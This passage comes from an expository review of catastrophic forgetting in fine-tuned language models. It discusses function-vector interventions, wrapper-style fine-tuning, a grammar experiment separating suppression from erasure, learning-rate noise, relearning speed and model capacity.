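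The second intervention is more convincing. Jiang and colleagues extracted the vector for the task the model had just learned and subtracted it during the test. In one case this raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Subtracting the new task's vector has no obvious way to supply the old skill, so the gain suggests that the new task's signal was interfering with an ability the model still had. Random vectors had a negligible effect in their tests on the original model, so it is less likely that the gain came from simply disturbing the activations.

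Jiang and colleagues describe these two numbers as HellaSwag scores, but none of the final HellaSwag scores in their results is 39.5. Llama 2 7B scored 39.47 on CommonsenseQA after the text-generation series, so they may have named the wrong benchmark. Its original scores on the two tests were almost the same, 57.89 and 57.37. If the numbers are for this model, subtracting the vector recovered a little over half of the loss, whichever benchmark was used.

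The missing half may not be lost skill. The formula for f_T sets the selected heads' total output to θ_T, but the interventions only add to or subtract from what the model has already computed. If the model's own signal for the new task is strong, some of it will remain. Replacing the heads' outputs would follow the formula more closely and better estimate how much skill survives.

An average gain also doesn't show how the results changed on individual questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of the intended one. If a vector uncovers an old skill, most of its gains should come from questions that the original model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model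 got wrong. Gains on other questions would suggest a different kind of improvement.

### Training with the vectors held in place

If drifting vectors cause forgetting, then keeping them still during fine-tuning should prevent it. Jiang and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss for a training example with prompt x and answer y:

−log P_now(y | x) + Σ ‖h_now(x) − h_before(x)‖² + 0.08 × KL

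The sum penalises changes in the outputs of the selected heads. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the previous model with the new task's function vector added at layer 9. It encourages the model to learn the new task by using functions it already has. Neither penalty requires data from the old tasks.

They combined this with four existing training methods on four series of tasks. For Llama 2 7B, average scores on general benchmarks rose by 5.44 points zero-shot and 17.52 points five-shot. The table gives results for the simplest of the four, which trains a new set of small add-on matrices for each task. The original model averaged 49.85 zero-shot and 54.43 five-shot.

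| Training series | Zero-shot, ordinary | Zero-shot, with penalties | Five-shot, ordinary | Five-shot, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 45.83 | 49.81 | 27.71 | 53.24 |
| Mixed tasks | 47.55 | 50.20 | 37.23 | 53.01 |
| TRACE (code, mathematics and others) | 46.17 | 53.09 | 38.08 | 54.25 |

These scores are very close to the original model's, and some zero-shot scores are higher. The model also learned the new tasks better than with ordinary training, by 1.70 points in the sentiment series, 3.52 in the mixed series and 12.13 in TRACE. The benefit was less consistent for Mistral 7B, whose zero-shot average fell by 2.41 points on the mixed series.

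This method works well in practice, but it provides weaker evidence about why models forget. The KL term keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version, which could protect its skills as well as its task inference. Jiang and colleagues also tested model averaging, which blends the original weights into the fine-tuned ones. Averaging has no term for function vectors, but it also reduced their drift and raised the five-shot score in the sentiment series from 27.71 to 44.26. Stable function vectors may therefore be a side effect of keeping the model close to the original.

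### Uncovering a skill or adding one

A function vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers to 190 different HellaSwag problems. If it raises accuracy across many of them, most of the ability to solve them must still be in the fine-tuned model. A vector is only useful if the rest of the network can act on it. For example, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, extracted from a base model, that made a reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps but did not have this effect in the base model.

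But a constant vector can also raise the score by correcting a consistent error in the model's output. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "positive" to a fifth of the HellaSwag questions because it has just learned sentiment analysis. A vector that makes "positive" less likely would recover many of those points. The model would then have kept its ability to choose a sensible ending, but the vector might have corrected a bias towards one answer rather than the model's inference about the task. Counting the sentiment labels among the wrong answers before and after the intervention would help show how much of the gain came from removing them.

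Vectors can do more when researchers optimise them for a task. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a single trained vector at one layer can recover a substantial part of the gain from fully training a reasoning model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained vectors to reproduce two abilities that no system prompt could bring out. On a task with integer inputs, the vector matched a model that had learned the ability from a teacher model's outputs. But on a counting task with counts from 11 to 15, beyond the teacher's training range, the model trained on the teacher's outputs got 11.1% right and the vector got 0.0%.

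Jiang and colleagues' vectors are averages of the model's own activations and were not trained to improve the score, so they are less likely to add a new ability. Testing them on unfamiliar versions of the old task would still be worthwhile, because a recovered skill should extend to those versions about as well as the original skill did.

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along one direction can activate such a pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case in which this kind of change reduced the model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by only 8%. Makelov and colleagues consider this problem less likely for interventions on the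 hidden state, which is where Jiang and colleagues add their vectors.

The largest limitation is that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned only the query and value matrices, so any part of an old skill stored in the feed-forward layers could not be directly overwritten. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), which covers ten open-weight models, reports that feed-forward matrices changed the most. In Qwen 3.5-397B, one type of feed-forward matrix drifted 2.7 times as far as the query matrices and 5.5 times as far as the value matrices. The finding that fine-tuning leaves old functions in place may therefore not hold for methods that train every weight.

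### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Earlier experiments on smaller models had supported the idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task asked for the letter "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count "b", using strings in which "b" often occurred exactly once more than "a". The model could get these right by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

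After fine-tuning, the model did badly at its old task, counting "a". Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would improve its performance on this task. When the model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability but made the model worse at counting "b". Although they chose the neurons to improve counting of "a", deleting so few is unlikely to have created a new counting procedure.

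They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In most cases the probes could recover the number of "a"s about as well as in the original model. The exception was a model that had rarely seen "b" in pretraining and was then fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, one tenth of the pretraining rate. Some kinds of fine-tuning can therefore damage the hidden ability.

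In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model put twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Both models started at 12%, so the difference is good evidence that the first model had kept something useful from pretraining.

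All this counts against erasure, but a wrapper is not necessarily a mistake about the task. Every counting prompt begins with tokens that specify which letter to count. Suppose the fine-tuned model is asked to count "a" in a string that contains three, and it answers four. It may have inferred that it should count "b", which would fit the task-inference account. Or it may have identified the task correctly and added one anyway, because the wrapper acts on every count. Removing the wrapper's neurons would fix the answer in both cases. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between a network that devotes less capacity to a feature and one whose later layers can no longer read the feature properly, which is a case of suppression.

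Later tests on larger models give the wrapper idea some support. After width pruning, which removes neurons from every layer, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and its base model both scored 13.7% on a test of following instructions. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) concludes that the pruning removed only what fine-tuning had added. But two badly damaged models could also reach the same low score for unrelated reasons.

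Experiments that transfer vectors between models are more informative. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from instruction-tuned models, using written instructions instead of demonstrations, and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models improved substantially and came close to the accuracy that the same vectors produced in the tuned models, so these base models could evidently do the tasks once they had the right signal.

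The same researchers compared the copies of OLMo-2 that its developers released after each training stage. Vectors from demonstrations worked at every stage, while vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model and improved with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to link instructions to tasks it could already do. If later fine-tuning can undo this link, a model could stop responding to instructions but still respond to demonstrations. Llama 2 7B showed the opposite pattern after the sentiment series, when demonstrations lowered its HellaSwag score.

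## Does the hidden skill survive long fine-tuning?

An old skill that survives a thousand steps of fine-tuning could still be lost after a million. To see when this happens, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the small transformers in their grammar experiment for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as the main network's pretraining.

### A grammar with rules to delete

The networks learned artificial text generated by the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. The grammar replaces a root symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on down to the tokens of the text. Each symbol has several possible pairs, called synonyms. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so the tokens determine the whole tree above them.

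In this small invented version, P and Q are the roots, and every symbol has two synonyms. Fine-tuning will keep one synonym of each symbol and delete the other.

| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | A B | C A |
| Q | C C | B A |
| A | x y | z x |
| B | y y | x z |
| C | y z | z z |

The full grammar produces 16 sequences of four tokens, but the kept rules produce only "x y y y" and "y z y z". The pair "z x" never appears in the fine-tuning data, but a network that retains the grammar still treats it as an A.

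That knowledge remains useful for prediction. Suppose the text begins "z x y". The pair "z x" stands for A, the kept rules put B after A, and B is written "y y", so the next token should be y. In "z z y", the first pair stands for C and another C follows, so the next token should be z. A network that had lost the meaning of the deleted pairs could not distinguish these cases.

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues used four levels of rules, 24 symbols per level and sequences of 16 tokens. Each symbol had six synonyms, and fine-tuning kept three, which reduced the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to about 344 million. Fine-tuning added no new rules, so the network mainly had to learn to avoid the deleted ones.

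They tracked what happened to the deleted rules in three ways:

- **Generation.** The network writes sequences, and the researchers work out which rules it used at each level. Before fine-tuning, half of them are rules that fine-tuning will delete.
- **Representation.** They take a sequence x made with kept rules and swap one of these rules for a deleted synonym, which gives x′. They then compare the network's hidden states h for the two sequences, after standardising their d coordinates:

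  q = average of h(x)·h(x′) / d

If q is close to 1, the network treats the synonyms as equivalent. For comparison, the researchers also replace the symbol itself with a different one, which gives a much lower value. To test prediction, they measure the loss on the last token of three kinds of sequences: those that use only kept rules, those that use only deleted rules, and those that use deleted rules everywhere except directly above the last token, such as "z x y y".

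### Output changes long before representations

The share of deleted rules in the text the network generated fell from one half to near zero at every level, beginning with the lowest. This took time roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of synonyms kept and ℓ is the level. With three synonyms kept, the rules at the root should take about five times as long to disappear as the lowest ones. Luo and colleagues derive the formula from the size of the first gradient step, which is smaller for higher levels. Their derivation strictly applies only to the lowest level, and they leave open why the formula also fits the others.

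Meanwhile q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. The loss on sequences made entirely of deleted rules rose as soon as the network stopped generating them, but when the deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss stayed near the best possible value until q began to fall. The pattern was the same when each symbol had eight or ten synonyms and fine-tuning kept half of them.

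This is strong evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the skill without erasing it, because the network has to interpret the deleted rules correctly to predict the last token. But it doesn't show that a prompt could bring the deleted rules back. When Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it still generated nearly all of the second half with kept rules.

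The task-inference account doesn't predict a recovery here, so this result isn't evidence against it. During pretraining, every grammar rule was sampled independently, so a deleted rule in the first half was never evidence that the second half would contain another. An ideal Bayesian reader would ignore it too. A prompt can restore a suppressed behaviour only if the pretraining text contains documents whose earlier parts indicate what kind of text comes later.

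### Why the representations eventually go

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise. Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. Even when the average gradient for a weight has fallen to zero, individual steps still move the weight back and forth.

They trained with Adam, so each step was roughly the size of the learning rate η. If t steps all move a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about ηt. If the directions are random, it travels only about η√t. To move a distance D therefore takes

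t ≈ D/η steps with a persistent gradient, and t ≈ (D/η)² steps with noise.

The table shows the number of steps needed to move a weight by 0.01.

| Learning rate | Persistent gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

They fine-tuned the network at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten to see which pattern each kind of forgetting follows. The generation curves lined up when plotted against ηt, and the representation curves against η²t. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as expected from accumulated noise.

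Alternatively, the network might damage its representations by continuing to push down the probability of the deleted rules. In another run, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any token whose logit (its score before conversion into a probability) was more than 8 below the highest. The share of deleted rules in the output then levelled off at a small value, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. Together, the two tests are good evidence that noise is the cause in this grammar, although nobody has repeated them in a large language model.

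Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, provide some evidence that random changes can also damage models of ordinary text. They added random noise to the weights of small pretrained models, which made the models worse at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. The experiment does not show how much noise a normal fine-tuning run accumulates.

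If noise is the cause, a lower learning rate should protect the old skill even when training continues until the model has learned just as much. For a fixed amount of progress c = ηt, the accumulated noise is η√t = √(ηc). Dividing the learning rate by 100 would reduce this noise by a factor of 10, but training would take 100 times as many steps.

Regularisation can also change how long the representations last. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and so away from its pretrained value, over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When weight decay acted faster than noise, the network lost its representations of the deleted rules sooner.

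Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values had the opposite effect. When the pull was strong enough, a linear probe trained only on the kept rules could identify the symbols behind the deleted rules almost perfectly throughout the run. The network still stopped generating the deleted rules just as quickly, so a small change in the weights must be enough to suppress them. The two-task model, in which the odds against the old task grow only logarithmically, omits noise and weight decay, so it overstates how long a hidden skill can last.

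### A model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in natural language. They pretrained a transformer with about 34 million weights on a mixture of English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100.

Researchers tracked what remained of a network's French by comparing its hidden states for coherent French sentences and for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. A network that has forgotten French should represent the two versions similarly. The similarity began to rise only after about 100 steps. Until then, a relevant French context also helped the network predict an English sentence as much as an English context did, but by the end of fine-tuning the French context hardly helped.

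Relearning slowed at about the same point. After 100 steps of training on English alone, the network recovered its French almost immediately when it was trained on bilingual text again. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much bilingual training as a network that had been trained only on English. Results were similar for recovering English after fine-tuning on French alone, and in experiments with English and Turkish.

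One measurement seems to contradict the shifted-prior explanation. The loss on a French sentence after a French context rose early, as French disappeared from the output. If the network only needed evidence that the text was French, several French sentences should have been enough to keep the loss low.

The way Luo and colleagues built the pretraining text removes the contradiction. They chose English or French at random for each sentence, so three French sentences in a row did not help predict the language of the fourth. They also measured this loss only on the first token of the new sentence, where the network must still guess the language. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a French sentence from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises by log 500, or about 6.2, even if the network's French has not worsened.

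A shifted prior would therefore produce the early rise, but damage to the model's French could too. A better test would use pretraining documents that each stay in one language. A French context would then be strong evidence that more French follows, so it should restore the model's French for as long as the representations last. Scoring the later words of each French sentence would also help, because by then the language is clear.

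This network lost its hidden French early in fine-tuning. A hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data. Weight decay is unlikely to explain such an early loss, since at these settings it would act over roughly 170,000 steps, and the runs without it showed a similar trend. Noise may not explain the loss either. The network trained on the restricted grammar had almost nothing new to learn, but new English text can keep improving a network's English, and those improvements may overwrite French directly. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so the cause of the French loss remains unknown.

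### Traces in larger models

They also fine-tuned two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files with uniform formatting. In one version, they converted all indentation to four spaces, and in another they rewrote two older styles of text formatting in a newer one. They report a similar separation of timescales only in limited cases. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about difficult skills, because a model that knows Python needs very little extra knowledge to indent with tabs.

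O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) provide more informative evidence in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end. Yet when the model failed every question about a fact, a statement of that fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model clearly retained something, but this could be familiarity with the wording rather than usable knowledge.

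In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the original fact was 37.6 points higher when they taught the later facts through varied examples instead of repeated statements. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. Repetition may have changed the task the model inferred, teaching it to recite a statement whatever the question, but they did not test this.

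Relearning speed can make a skill look more or less intact than it is. In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the deleted rules took longer to relearn as fine-tuning went on, even while the linear probe was still almost perfect. The network had pushed the rules' probabilities further down and needed more steps to raise them again, so slow relearning does not prove that a skill has been erased.

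Fast relearning doesn't prove that the whole skill survived either. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them to French. The models' accuracy on German fell almost to the level they reached on scrambled audio, but they later relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training on it. They had mostly kept a sensitivity to the sounds of German. The traces of German were mainly in the lowest layers, and swapping those layers with the ones from a model that had never learned German reduced the advantage most.

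In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B relearned partly forgotten facts with about 18% fewer updates than it needed for facts it had never seen. As a stricter control, the study included facts whose names and answers the model had seen separately but never together. The model relearned the forgotten facts faster than it learned these, so the advantage came from having learned the pairings before. However, the model was still somewhat better at the old facts before relearning began, so the experiment doesn't test complete forgetting.

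### When a model runs out of room

A model can also lose an old skill because it has no room for both the old and the new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this with networks of 6 million weights, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000. The researchers then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data.

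The briefly pretrained network improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one pretrained for longer got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish. Earlier studies estimate that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a network of this size can store at most 3 megabytes. The network pretrained for longer had probably used almost all of that capacity.

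A shifted prior can't easily explain this loss, because each sequence began with a token that identified its source. The model did not have to guess whether it was reading English or Spanish. *Forgetting in Language Models* points out that without this token, the loss on the old text would have risen even if the model had forgotten nothing. The penalty also kept training the model to predict the old text correctly after the token for that text, so any remaining decline in its English was probably a loss of skill.

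Springer and colleagues instead argue that long pretraining makes models forget more because it makes their weights more sensitive to any change. This could account for much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. But if sensitivity were the only problem, a penalty on changed predictions should lead the model to a solution that works for both languages. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained networks did not reach the target performance on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. This suggests that the networks lacked capacity, though very slow optimisation could produce the same result.

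A larger model seems to have had enough room. When the researchers trained the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 chat model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty prevented almost all forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama 3 8B's pretraining used 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight, far fewer than the 17,000 in the extreme case. But developers have trained some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, and those could have little room left.

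Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting in the small English and Spanish networks, but each further reduction helped less. One would expect this if part of the damage came from noise and part from persistent gradients, because when training continues to the same result, a lower learning rate reduces only the noise.

### How long the account can hold

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two ways a mixture model can forget: mass forgetting, where the weight on the old component collapses to zero, and old-component drift, where the component itself moves away from the old data. The task-inference account explains mass forgetting, and it can hold only until drift has damaged the skill.

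In the grammar experiment, the period when the old skill was hidden but undamaged began after a time proportional to 1/η and ended after a time proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. A low learning rate therefore lengthens this period. A pull towards the pretrained weights also lengthens it, while strong weight decay can shorten it. If the old and new skills compete for the same weights, or the model has little spare capacity, the damage may begin before the old behaviour disappears, and implicit task inference may never explain the forgetting.

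Demonstrations of the old task should stop helping once the hidden skill no longer survives fine-tuning. The model has to interpret a demonstration to use it, and in the grammar experiment, the ability to interpret deleted rules failed as their representations changed. The skill and the ability to use demonstrations would then deteriorate together. If demonstrations no longer help, the experimenter may have tested the model too late, so the result counts against the task inference account only if demonstrations also fail at earlier checkpoints.

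Repeating a fine-tuning run at half the learning rate would show whether noise or a persistent gradient eventually damages the skill. A persistent gradient should take twice as many steps to suppress the zero-shot score. If noise damages the skill, demonstrations should keep restoring it for about four times as many steps as before. If they stop working after only twice as many, a persistent gradient is overwriting the skill as well as suppressing the zero-shot score.
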